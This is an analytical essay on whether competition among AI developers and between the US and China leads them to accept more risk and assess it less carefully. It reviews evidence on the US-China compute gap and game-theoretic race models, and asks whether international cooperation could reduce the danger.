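# Whether racing to build AI makes developers accept more risk and assess it less well, and whether international cooperation helps

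## The claim and the terms it uses

Companies in several countries, chiefly the United States and China, are competing to build the most capable artificial intelligence, and governments increasingly treat the outcome as economically and strategically important. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, wrote in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that each company and each country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI progress. Their statement reflects an older and broader claim that developers who fear losing take risks they would otherwise refuse and examine those risks less carefully, and that openness or international cooperation could undo at least some of the damage.

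Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) likened the AI race to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would do better if both held back. The comparison assumes that going first brings an advantage, that caution carries some disadvantage, and that a rival's disaster would not harm a developer enough to change its decision.

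A definition can also assume the conclusion. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, defines competitive dynamics as developers or states racing for advantage and so "increasing the risk they release unsafe and error-prone systems". This makes racing risky by definition, because a rivalry that left risk unchanged would not qualify. A more neutral definition of a *race dynamic* is a situation in which each developer speeds up because others might get there first. An *arms race* is a race dynamic between states that each seek military or strategic advantage. Two companies competing for the same customers can therefore be in a race dynamic without being in an arms race. A *race to the bottom*, the outcome many people fear, is a situation in which developers repeatedly cut precautions in response to their rivals' cuts.

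The claim also combines two kinds of failure. *Risk acceptance* is how much known danger a developer will accept in order to proceed. *Risk assessment* is finding out how large the danger is, through testing, analysis and outside review. Suppose a company tests a model for months, concludes that it has a 5% chance of causing a disaster, and releases it anyway. A competitor releases a similar model after a week without ever estimating the risk. The public may face the same danger from both, but only the first company knew enough to decide whether to accept it. A legal limit of 1% would stop the first company, but it would do little about the second unless the law also required developers to measure the risk.

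European rules separate assessing risk from deciding whether to accept it. Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* sets out the voluntary code that helps developers comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories commit to identifying and analysing a model's most serious risks and, in a separate commitment, to deciding whether those risks are acceptable. Analysts at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, stress that a developer must fix its criteria in advance so that it cannot loosen them as a launch approaches. Each developer still chooses how much risk to accept, so competitive pressure can lead a company to set lenient criteria at the start, or to test so lightly that its risk estimate meets even strict criteria.

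Taken apart, the claim has five premises:

1. Arriving first is worth a great deal.
2. Precautions cost speed.
3. Each racer therefore accepts more risk than it would alone.
4. Racers also assess risk less well.
5. Openness or cooperation can reverse the effect.

The claims about risk acceptance, risk assessment and cooperation could each be true even if the others were false. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) make the general point that evidence for one step of an argument does not automatically support the whole pathway. A developer under pressure may run fewer tests because tests take time, even if its appetite for risk never changes. Cooperation might be worth having even if racing did little harm, for example because it spreads good testing methods.

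### Harm to others and the pressure of a race

A *private risk* falls only on whoever takes it, so a cautious developer can avoid it. In the laboratory game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), for example, a player who chose unsafe development raised only their own chance of a setback. A *shared hazard* is a disaster that harms every competitor, whoever causes it. Caution protects a developer much less from a shared hazard, because a rival's mistake can still harm it.

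Most of the dangers people worry about in AI also affect people who neither built nor bought the system. A developer that bears only part of the harm will take too much risk even if it has no rival. Economists call the part it does not bear an externality, and pollution is the textbook case. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence written for governments, discusses this problem separately from the trade-off between speed and safety, which competition makes worse.

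A company may release a risky model because of competition or because it would bear only part of the harm, as a made-up example shows. A company worth $100 billion has a model with a 5% chance of causing a disaster that would wipe out the company and cost the world $1 trillion in all. Another year of work would reduce the chance to 1%. The delay would avoid $40 billion in expected losses for the world but only $4 billion for the company, which cannot lose more than it is worth. If waiting would cost the company $10 billion in revenue, it releases the model now, even without a rival. If waiting would cost only $2 billion, it waits, unless a competitor would take another $5 billion of its business during the year.

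Racing raised the risk only in that last case. An observer who saw only the release could not tell it from the case with no competitor, so recklessness in an AI company is weak evidence about the effect of racing. The right comparison is with what the same company would have done without competitors, which may already fall well short of what the public would want.

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, then all at OpenAI, begin with a company that is certain to be first. They expect it to invest in safety to the extent that customers, courts and regulators penalize it for failures. They think these incentives are weaker in AI than in most industries because buyers cannot judge how safe a model is, the developers themselves may not know, and many of the victims would be third parties. They then add competitors and argue that investment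 in safety falls further.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to estimate how much more risk developers accept when they race. It models three labs as they progress from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any lab destroys what all three stand to gain. Each lab decides how much of its computing power to spend on making models more capable, and it accepts another month of delay only if that month reduces the danger enough. Gan measures danger as cumulative hazard, which is the sum of the monthly rates of catastrophe.

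If one rule binds all three labs, the threshold is *r*, the monthly discount rate, which measures how much less a gain is worth if it comes a month later. If the labs decide separately, each counts only a third of the hazard it adds but keeps the full benefit of arriving earlier, so the threshold rises to 3*r*, or *Nr* with *N* labs. A prize for speed raises it to *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π. The term π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain, which Gan sets at one half, and κ, set at 0.075, measures how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds of winning.

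| Situation in Gan's model | Hazard a month's delay must remove | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rule for all three labs | 0.25% | 69 months | 6% |
| Separate labs, no prize for speed | 0.75% | 55 months | 12% |
| Separate labs racing for a prize | 8.3% | 18 months | 75% |

The share of the risk attributed to the contest depends on which cause is removed first. Reading the table from the top, ignoring harm to others raises the chance of catastrophe from 6% to 12%, and the contest raises it from there to 75%, which is 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. If each lab instead had to count all the hazard it adds while the prize stayed in place, the chance would fall from 75% to 33%, and the contest would explain only 39% of the gap. The order matters because the two causes multiply. A lab that ignores two thirds of the hazard it adds responds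 three times as strongly to any private reward for speed.

The inputs are also questionable. The 75% comes from a worked example by a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project. Replacing it with 25% lowers the share of the gap that the contest explains from 65% to 44%, averaged over the two orders. Gan also chose κ so that racing labs would put half their computing power into research. The calculation therefore shows how strong the prize's incentive must be if labs race at that speed for the reasons in the model, but not whether they do. Without the prize, the labs would put a third of one percent of their computing power into research, which is hard to believe of any real company, with or without rivals. This is probably partly because the model leaves out customer revenue. These problems don't undermine the method, which is to remove the prize, keep the harm to others, and see what is left.

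### What would count as evidence

A *first-mover advantage* is the extra gain from arriving before rivals. Evidence for a large one would include leads that last, customers who find it hard to switch, and leaders who lock up scarce chips and staff. Leads that vanish within months would be evidence against it. Askell and her co-authors concede that the advantage may not exist in AI, since latecomers can free-ride on the leader's research and enter with a better idea of the market and the rules. They add that the race may have no finish line, in which case developers compete to stay ahead rather than to reach a particular point. A company that expects the winner to take everything will race just as hard even if it is wrong.

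The *safety-speed trade-off* is the extent to which precautions delay or weaken a product. Evidence of one would include launches delayed by testing and chips moved from capability research to safety work. The trade-off is smaller if tests run alongside other work, or if precautions also make the product more reliable and easier to sell, and competition then gives developers less reason to skip them.

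The premise that racing makes developers accept more risk is the hardest to test, because we cannot observe the same frontier developer without rivals. Experiments can make that comparison if they vary the rivalry. Fernández Domingos and Han kept it constant and varied the size of the private risk. Their results are evidence about how people behave once they are in a race, but cannot show what effect the race itself has. They describe direct empirical evidence on the whole question as limited. Outside the laboratory, the strongest evidence for the premise would be a developer loosening a safety rule soon after a rival's advance and giving the rival as its reason. A developer holding a model back while a rival pulls ahead would be evidence against it.

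Even in a clear case, a company may proceed because it thinks the danger is small, not because it has become more tolerant of risk. Few companies publish a figure that would show which explanation is right. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, their safety frameworks (published rules on which dangers they test for and what they do if they find them) typically lack the explicit numerical limits found in aviation and nuclear power. There is even less evidence about states. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative were to lag behind a rival. That is a conjecture about the future, and the way to check it is to look at how states behaved in earlier technology races.

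*Risk assessment.* Testing leaves more evidence to study. Researchers can ask how many days the testers had, which tests a company dropped, and whether outside reviewers saw the model before or after launch. The premise would be supported if companies tested for less time and less thoroughly whenever a competitor's release was near, and undermined if rivals tried to outdo each other in the quality of their tests. But models change, and a company may still learn less from a long test of a model that is harder to examine than it once did from a short test of an earlier one.

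A signed agreement is weak evidence by itself that international cooperation helps, since developers may promise only what they already meant to do. Supporting evidence would have to show that developers changed their conduct and that the parties had some means of *verification*, or checking that others kept their word. Openness about progress needs separate treatment because it could ease or increase the pressure to race. A leader may relax if it learns that its rival is far behind, but hurry if the rival is close.

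### The case that rivalry breeds caution

Some researchers reject the assumption that competition always increases risk-taking, partly because fear of a shared disaster can restrain competitors. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two profit-seeking firms that would both lose everything in a disaster. When the danger is low, they race. When it is high enough, racing forever is no longer an equilibrium, and the firms restrain each other without a government forcing them to. In between, either outcome can sustain itself, so much depends on what each firm expects the other to do. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, find that a state lagging behind a moderately hostile leader leaves a risky technology alone unless it catches up, while a state close behind a bitter enemy takes the risk.

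Competition for customers can also lead firms to spend more on safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) considers firms that build products on one supplier's language model, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice. Accidents cost an agency money, so a safer chatbot lowers its costs and lets it take sales from competitors. Firms therefore generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's joint profit. Gan's labs hurry for the same reason, to take business from rivals. Whether this motive leads to more safety or more haste depends on whether the market rewards the safer product or the earlier one. Tsoy's result covers only everyday errors and explicitly excludes catastrophes. The supplier of the underlying model, whose position is closest to a frontier developer's, may also spend too little on safety because the firms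 using its model keep part of the benefit.

People who hope for a *race to the top*, in which better safety practice wins staff, customers or trust and rivals copy it, rely on a similar mechanism. Their best precedent is the pharmaceutical industry. Drug companies compete fiercely to reach the market early, yet Askell and her co-authors see no general race to the bottom on product safety among them. They think the most plausible reason is that regulation, liability and customers make drug companies pay for more of the harm they cause. If they are right, the danger of a race depends heavily on how much of the harm they cause competitors would have had to pay for if there were no race.

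## Whether AI development is an arms race

The value of arriving first depends on who is competing and for what. Companies compete for customers, staff and investors. The United States and China compete over general AI, meaning systems that can do most kinds of intellectual work. Armed forces compete over particular military uses, such as drones, cyberattacks and intelligence analysis. Commentators often treat evidence about one contest as proof of another, for example by citing technology companies' spending to show that two countries are racing for world power.

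### The case for a race and the case against

American leaders talk as if they are in a race. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match the most competent humans at most mental tasks. The Trump administration put "Winning the race" in the title of its 2025 AI plan, and in September 2026 Trump declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" (all three statements are collected in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). Company leaders say similar things. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that a lead would put China's projects "in a position to militarily dominate democracies" (quoted in Bauschard 2026, *The Race to What?*).

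US policy partly fits the description of an arms race. The United States restricts China's purchases of the most advanced AI chips, and a government that only wanted its own companies to do well would have less reason to hold a rival back. Spending is also high. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimated the largest American technology companies' spending on computing clusters in 2026 at about $670 billion, or about 2% of US GDP. Chinese companies spend far less. In written testimony to a House committee in April 2026, Chan compared Alibaba's plan to invest over $53 billion in AI across three years with the roughly $80 billion that Microsoft spent in 2025 alone. However, this money comes mostly from companies, and a company with no rivals would also build data centres if customers wanted them.

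Competitors also have reason to hurry because they expect AI to speed up AI research. Suppose one developer is six months ahead when its AI starts to make research ten times as fast. By the time its rival reaches the same point, the leader will have made as much progress as it would have made in five years at the old pace. A small lead could then become what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a *decisive strategic advantage*, one large enough to achieve "complete world domination". A state in second place would then be in great danger, which is the main reason people give for racing to AGI.

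In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) denied that such a race had begun. They count a developer as racing only if its main aim is to reach AGI before anyone else, which is a stricter test than the definition of a race dynamic. They pointed out that governments were investing little in the most advanced systems, that researchers still moved between labs and countries, and that many leading models were open-weight, so anyone could download them. With Rendall, they added in October 2026 that the US had repeatedly loosened its chip controls and that neither country showed the secrecy of the nuclear arms race.

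Some of this evidence is dated. The technology commentator Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that in November 2026 the US government and American labs moved to stop chip smuggling, the rental of chips abroad and the use of American models' outputs for training. Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* that Alibaba has kept the more powerful version of its latest flagship model closed. The evidence also has little bearing on companies. Researchers' free movement between labs may be a sign that rivals are bidding for them.

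### What China is aiming for

According to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026), American companies are trying to build the most advanced models, while China pursues wide global adoption of cheaper, open ones. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (2026), says Beijing is explicitly focused on using AI to advance manufacturing. Some Chinese researchers believe that combining AI with robots is a better route to general intelligence than building ever better models. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher whom Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite, found that neither China's public rhetoric nor the available evidence on its investment supports the view that it is racing to AGI.

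It is harder to say what China would do if it had more chips. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes Chinese developers' different direction to industry constraints as well as Beijing's policy. A country short of chips would favour cheap models and factory robots whether or not it wanted to lead at the frontier. Wang used to think that China would have almost every other advantage over the United States if it solved its shortage of computing capacity, but now sees other serious weaknesses, including a sluggish economy and AI labs that have to fear the state. A better test of China's aims would be whether it spread a large new supply of chips across the economy or concentrated them on a few frontier projects. Public evidence also can't rule out a secret programme. For now, there is decent evidence that China isn't putting AGI first, but that evidence doesn't show that it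 would make the same choice with more chips.

### How talk of a race can start one

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) saw a danger in describing AI development as a race. They accepted that this rhetoric partly reflected real changes, since research groups were competing for scarce talent and China had announced ambitious goals for global leadership. They examined the risks of both the race narrative and an actual race, including corner-cutting on safety and a greater chance of conflict. They also considered how researchers might respond, and how people could describe the rush to powerful AI in ways that encourage collaboration.

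Talk can start a race because each side's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Suppose two governments would each prefer to hold back if the other does. One then announces that it must win. The other fears that restraint would leave it exposed, so it speeds up, which seems to prove the first government right. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call this a potential self-fulfilling prophecy. They add that racing can also falsely convince a rival that mutual restraint was never possible.

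Ó hÉigeartaigh concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence comes "almost entirely" from people and organisations associated with the United States. Some of them probably believe it, but the story is also useful to them. OpenAI, for example, has argued that certain rules, including those on copyrighted material, would damage America's prospects against China. Because these companies have so much to gain, their statements are poor evidence of what China is doing, though better evidence of what American leaders believe or want others to believe.

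There is no good evidence that the rhetoric has changed China's behaviour. When Amodei called in September 2026 for slower development alongside continued chip restrictions, China's foreign ministry denounced "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". That reply shows distrust, which makes cooperation harder, but it isn't evidence that China sped up AI development.

### How close the contestants are

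Wang estimates that American labs were six to nine months ahead of Chinese labs in November 2026. But MeriTalk, reporting on Stanford University's AI Index, put the best American model only 2.7% ahead in March 2026, and the lead had changed hands several times since early 2025. The two figures don't necessarily conflict, because a difference of a few points on a test can correspond to months of work, especially once the best models have little room left to improve on it.

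The gap in computing power is much wider. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied Horinger, one of China's largest AI data centres, for the research group Epoch AI. They used satellite images of its cooling equipment to work out how much power its computers could draw, and Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips it held. They put its capacity at the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, has about 14 times as much. Cottier and Bye expect Horinger to remain far behind until at least 2028.

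Comparing two sites doesn't show how far apart the two countries are. Wang puts the total American advantage at roughly seven to one, and Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts it at about nine to one. The gap in chip production is larger. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. China would fall further behind if it had to rely on Huawei, but Chinese companies also use foreign chips, and Nvidia sells to many countries besides the United States. China has the advantage in electricity. By Wang's figures, it has added nearly 2,000 gigawatts of generating capacity since 2020, compared with about 200 in the United States. Yew and Wen (2026), in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, think this could help China narrow the gap, but more electricity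 can't make up for a shortage of chips.

The size of the lead matters because the leader could use that time to work on safety. Amodei argues that American companies can slow down only by the amount of their lead over China. Wang estimates that lead at six to nine months. The companies could use it only once, unless they rebuilt it or China slowed down too. Parrack thinks the United States has more time than this, because labs increasingly use computing power to do the work of researchers. A leading American lab has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart, and Parrack estimates that this makes its research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. The speed-up is smaller than the difference in computing power because researchers can't run every step of a project at once.

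These figures support the view that American companies feel the strongest pressure from one another. A six-month lead would let any of them delay a launch by several weeks if Chinese labs were their only competitors. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are all ahead of the Chinese labs, so a company that delayed alone would risk losing customers to its American rivals long before a Chinese model caught up. This is an inference from the size of the gaps, since nobody has measured the two pressures separately. The inference also leaves out competition on price. More American companies are using Chinese models even though these remain behind the frontier, so Chinese labs can take business without winning a race to AGI.

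### What first place is worth

Leading in AI brings a company revenue. Wang argues that American labs attract many of the world's best engineers with their revenue and computing power. Having those engineers could help a leader stay ahead. A state's case for racing depends much more on whether AGI would bring a decisive advantage, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give several reasons to doubt that it would.

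Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine AI progress as a series of numbered levels. A country at level 30 might be able to dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. First place would then be worth little without a long lead, and long leads are hard to keep. Rivals can copy a model by training on its outputs, or steal it. They report that AI companies generally reach only the second or third of five security levels, and that only the fifth would protect them against a determined effort by a well-resourced state. A rival that expected to lose could also sabotage the leader's data centres. Rapid self-improvement might produce a longer lead, but it would also make the leader more likely to lose control of its own systems, in which case nobody would hold the advantage.

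They express the dispute as a game between two equal competitors. Only the order of the payoffs matters, not their exact size.

| What a competitor and its rival do | Payoff according to supporters of racing | Payoff after Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's changes |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 |
| It races and the rival holds back | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |
| It holds back and the rival races | 0 | 0 |

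The original payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the value of racing alone because they think domination is less likely than supporters believe, and the value of a mutual race because they think the risks are greater. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, but under their payoffs it is still as good as holding back if the rival holds back, and better if the rival races. A government that can't tell what its rival will do therefore still has a reason to race.

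Their case needs further support, and they argue that restraint makes the rival less likely to race and that deterrence and cooperation give a government other ways to stop the rival. They also acknowledge that human extinction might be much worse than losing to an adversary. If that made a mutual race worse than defeat, holding back would be the better choice even against a rival that was certain to race.

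People who think a lead is necessary for security often accept that AI is dangerous. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that with a healthy lead, the United States could "cash in" part of it to get safety right, and then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. Anthropic made the related argument in 2026 that a commanding lead for democracies by 2028 would help efforts to engage Chinese experts on safety. Anthropic would benefit commercially from the tighter restrictions on Chinese labs that it recommends.

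Rendall and his co-authors reply that Aschenbrenner's plan requires the United States to reach superintelligence without provoking a preventive war, and then either intimidate China into accepting its terms or disarm it without unacceptable harm. The United States would also have to use its lead to work on safety, and they see little sign that the Trump administration wants to. The danger of war is uncertain even by their account, since they find it hard to imagine either country attacking a nuclear-armed rival over research that looks harmless. A visible intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improved itself, could make an attack more likely. Bauschard adds that an overwhelming American lead might look to China like "a closing window" in which to act.

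Parrack accepts that the United States needs to stay ahead but doesn't think it needs to develop AI at full speed. If China devoted half its computing power to research, the United States could match that effort and still have about 17 times as much left as China to run AI across its economy and armed forces. Parrack's argument depends on chip controls holding and on American labs becoming much harder to steal from. If the labs can't protect their models, developing AI at full speed won't secure the lead either.

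A lead in general AI may be worth even less to armed forces, at least at first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite work by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe on earlier general-purpose technologies, which suggests that countries are unlikely to turn AI advances into military dominance quickly. Drones also require minerals, factories and trained units, so the country with the best models might not have the strongest drone force. Nuclear weapons may be the exception, because some analysts fear that AI could locate submarines and mobile missile launchers well enough to make a first strike tempting. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures would defeat even superintelligence. Fear of such a breakthrough could drive an arms race even if the breakthrough is impossible.

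The evidence for a race is therefore strongest among American companies, where several labs are closely matched and spending heavily. Chip controls and official rhetoric show that the US government wants to stay ahead of China, but there is much less evidence that China is racing the US to AGI. Benchmark scores and data-centre capacity are poor measures of the military contest, which depends on what each side's forces can actually build and use.

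## Why a race can lower safety: the formal models

Developers can compete hard without taking more risk, so evidence of a race doesn't show that the race is dangerous. Economists and political scientists have used game theory to work out when competition would lead a developer to cut precautions. They make assumptions about what each developer wants, can do and knows. Then they look for a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices in which no developer could do better by changing only its own choice. The results follow from the assumptions, so debate about the models should focus on whether the assumptions are right.

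### The basic model

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) imagine *n* teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and a maximum μ. Each team then chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI works safely with probability equal to the winning team's *s*, and otherwise causes a disaster.

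A team values its own safe success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe success at 1 − *e*, where *e*, the team's *enmity*, is how much worse that outcome is for the team than its own safe success. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't care who succeeds safely, and a team with *e* = 1 considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster. A company with no ill will towards its competitors could still have a high *e* if losing would bankrupt it.

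Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and his co-authors thought this was close to the real situation in 2013, because research groups knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. All the teams are in the same position, so if they all choose the same *s*, each wins with probability 1/*n*.

Now let one team cut its safety level by a tiny amount ε. This has two effects:

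- The team's chance of winning rises by ε/μ. The winner's AI works with probability *s* whoever builds it, and if it works, the team gets 1 for winning and 1 − *e* for losing. Winning is therefore worth *se* more than losing, and the expected gain from the cut is ε × *se*/μ.
- With probability 1/*n*, the team would have won anyway. Its AI is now less likely to work by ε, so the expected cost of the cut is ε/*n*.

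As long as the gain is larger than the cost, every team has a reason to cut further. They stop when the two are equal:

*se*/μ = 1/*n*, so *s* = μ/(*en*)

Since *s* can't exceed 1, the teams take full precautions whenever μ is at least *en*. Otherwise the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(*en*). With μ = 1, the formula gives these results:

| Teams | Enmity | Safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
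| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 5 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |

If the two bitter rivals in the first row both start at full safety, a team that makes a small cut gains 1 per unit of safety given up and loses only ½, so both cut. As they do, winning becomes worth less, because the winner's AI is less likely to work. They stop at *s* = 0.5, where the gain has fallen to ½ and equals the loss. Neither has gained an advantage, because both made the same cuts, but each team's expected payoff has fallen from 0.5 to 0.25.

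With five teams, cutting safety improves a team's chance of winning by as much as before, but the expected loss from the cut falls from ½ to ⅕, because each team will probably lose and its precautions matter only if it wins. Lower enmity reduces the gain from a cut. When *e* is 0.5, winning is worth only half as much, so the gain at full safety is ½. With two teams, that only equals the expected loss, so neither has a reason to start cutting. A larger μ also makes the race safer, because the teams' capabilities are further apart and a small cut in safety overturns fewer leads. If μ were 2, the danger from five bitter rivals would fall from 80% to 60%.

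Competition therefore doesn't always reduce safety, even in the model people most often cite for the claim that it does. Two moderately hostile teams in that model take every precaution. But the model can't be used to estimate how much real-world danger comes from racing, because racing causes all the danger in the model. A team with no rivals would always choose *s* = 1, since the only downside of precautions is a lower chance of winning the race, whereas a real company might take too much risk even without rivals. Armstrong and colleagues also find that the danger is greater if the teams know how capable they are, which is relevant to whether openness helps.

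### A race with many rounds

In the basic model, each team chooses its precautions once. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race with many rounds, in which players can react to one another. Each round brings a small benefit, and whoever finishes first wins a large prize. Safe play costs money and takes longer. An unsafe player moves *v* times as fast but may suffer a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. The probability of such a setback is *p* for a player that is unsafe throughout the race.

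Some players always act safely, some always act unsafely, and others start safely and then copy their opponent's choice from the previous round. Players tend to imitate those who earn more, and Han and his co-authors calculate which strategy spreads through a population of 100.

In a short race, the prize matters far more than the benefits along the way. It is then enough to compare how much of the prize each player can expect per round:

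| Players | What the safe player gets | What the unsafe player gets |
|---|---|---|
| Both safe | ½ each | – |
| One safe, one unsafe | 0 | (1 − *p*)*v* |
| Both unsafe | – | (1 − *p*)*v*/2 each |

Two safe players do better than two unsafe ones if ½ is more than (1 − *p*)*v*/2, that is, if *p* is above 1 − 1/*v*. But safe play spreads only if it earns more than unsafe play against an opponent who is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. This requires ½ to be more than (1 − *p*)*v* + (1 − *p*)*v*/2, so *p* must be above 1 − 1/(3*v*).

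If unsafe players are 1.5 times as fast, the two thresholds are 33% and 78%. At risks between these thresholds, the players would do better if everyone were safe, but unsafe play spreads anyway. At a 60% risk of a setback, for example, two safe players get 0.5 each and two unsafe players get 0.3 each. An unsafe player who meets a safe one gets 0.6, so this is a prisoner's dilemma.

At a 70% risk, the unsafe player would get only 0.45 against a safe opponent, so a player sure that its opponent would be safe would be safe too. Unsafe play still spreads, because a safe player gets nothing if its opponent is unsafe. Reassuring players that their opponents will be safe would solve the problem at 70% but not at 60%, where players would have to change the payoffs or bind themselves to playing safe.

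Players who copy their opponents don't change this outcome in a short race, because they have already fallen behind by the time they respond. More competitors make the outcome worse by raising the chance that at least one of them is unsafe and wins.

Han and colleagues also find conditions under which they think regulation would do harm. When the risk is below 33%, players earn more on average if everyone plays unsafe. In a very long race, the benefits of each round matter more than the final prize, so safe play usually spreads, and players can be more careful than is good for them. But these welfare calculations include only what the players earn. A 30% risk of a setback might be acceptable to two companies and still be terrible for their customers and neighbours. Han and colleagues also examine setbacks that harm other competitors, and their results for short races stay the same, but this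 still leaves out everyone outside the race.

### More rivals and closer rivals

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide their resources between speed, which improves their chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely. It holds the industry's total resources fixed, because the extra money and staff that new competitors bring could themselves make the race riskier. In the model, when the same resources are spread over more firms, the industry spends more of them on speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

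Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI forward, but the effect on safety depends on how many firms there are. With few firms, it can make AGI safer, because firms spend some of the extra money on safety. Above a critical number of firms, it makes AGI riskier. Limits on computing power could therefore make AGI less safe in an industry with few firms, though they would still delay it.

The gap between competitors matters as well as their number. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe model two states that gradually learn how to use a dangerous technology. At any time, a state can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version it understands better, or wait. The powerful version is more likely to win the contest but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states. A state that waits long enough masters the technology and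 can then use it safely, but its rival may win first.

A close race between two states can be safer or more dangerous than an unequal one, depending on how hostile the states are and how good the laggard's technology is. A state that has fallen behind can choose only from primitive versions of AI, and even these are risky because it barely understands them. If it is hostile enough to its rival to deploy one anyway, catching up lowers the danger, because it can then get the same performance from a version it understands better. If it was holding off on deployment, catching up raises the danger, because both states then deploy something.

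Stafford and his co-authors also find that making a technology safer can increase the overall danger. In one example, where enmity is 0.3, two unequal states can both wait if deploying the most powerful version carries more than about a 20% risk of disaster. If researchers reduce that risk to just under 17%, both states deploy the most powerful version they have at every stage of the race. The overall danger rises because there are many more deployments, although each is a little safer. Further safety improvements do reduce the danger, because the states are already taking as much risk as they can.

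The reversal happens only near the point at which states change their behaviour, so it doesn't mean that safety research is usually harmful. Stafford and his co-authors also compare only the safest equilibrium available at each level of risk. Their finding about enmity is more robust, since more enmity never makes the race safer in their model.

### When a shared disaster restrains competitors

Fudenberg and Koh's two-firm model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* shows how high a shared hazard must be before it restrains competitors. Each firm can develop its technology at any speed from 0 to 1 and change that speed at any time. The level of capability that society can handle safely rises at a fixed speed *g*, which is less than 1. A disaster becomes possible only once the more advanced firm passes this level, and the risk depends on how far above it that firm is.

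There is no finish line and no single prize. A firm's profits grow at a rate of α as its own technology advances and shrink at a rate of β as its rival's does, with α larger than β. The firms can race at full speed or pace themselves by keeping to speed *g*, which carries no risk. Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger of racing as an *effective hazard*, the constant rate of disaster that would make racing exactly as unattractive as the actual, changing risk does. The outcome depends on two cutoffs:

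| Effective hazard | What the firms can sustain |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Racing only |
| Between the cutoffs | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | Pacing, but not racing in all circumstances |

The lower cutoff is the extra profit growth the two firms get when both race. If the danger is smaller than that, both prefer racing to mutual restraint. The upper cutoff is what a leader gives up by slowing down while its rival keeps racing. If the danger is greater than that, the leader slows down anyway, because it sets the frontier and can lower the risk on its own. With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = ½, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.

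Between the cutoffs, both firms would be better off pacing themselves, but neither can achieve this alone. In Fudenberg and Koh's example with an effective hazard of 0.9, a leader slows down until its rival catches up, while the rival keeps racing. The leader earns about 1.5% less than if it had raced throughout, and that small loss is enough to keep the race going.

If the leader is already far beyond the safe level, it races on forever even when the hazard is very high, because waiting for safety to catch up would take too long and the existing technology would remain dangerous in the meantime. The risk of a shared disaster therefore restrains developers most before they have got far ahead of what they can control.

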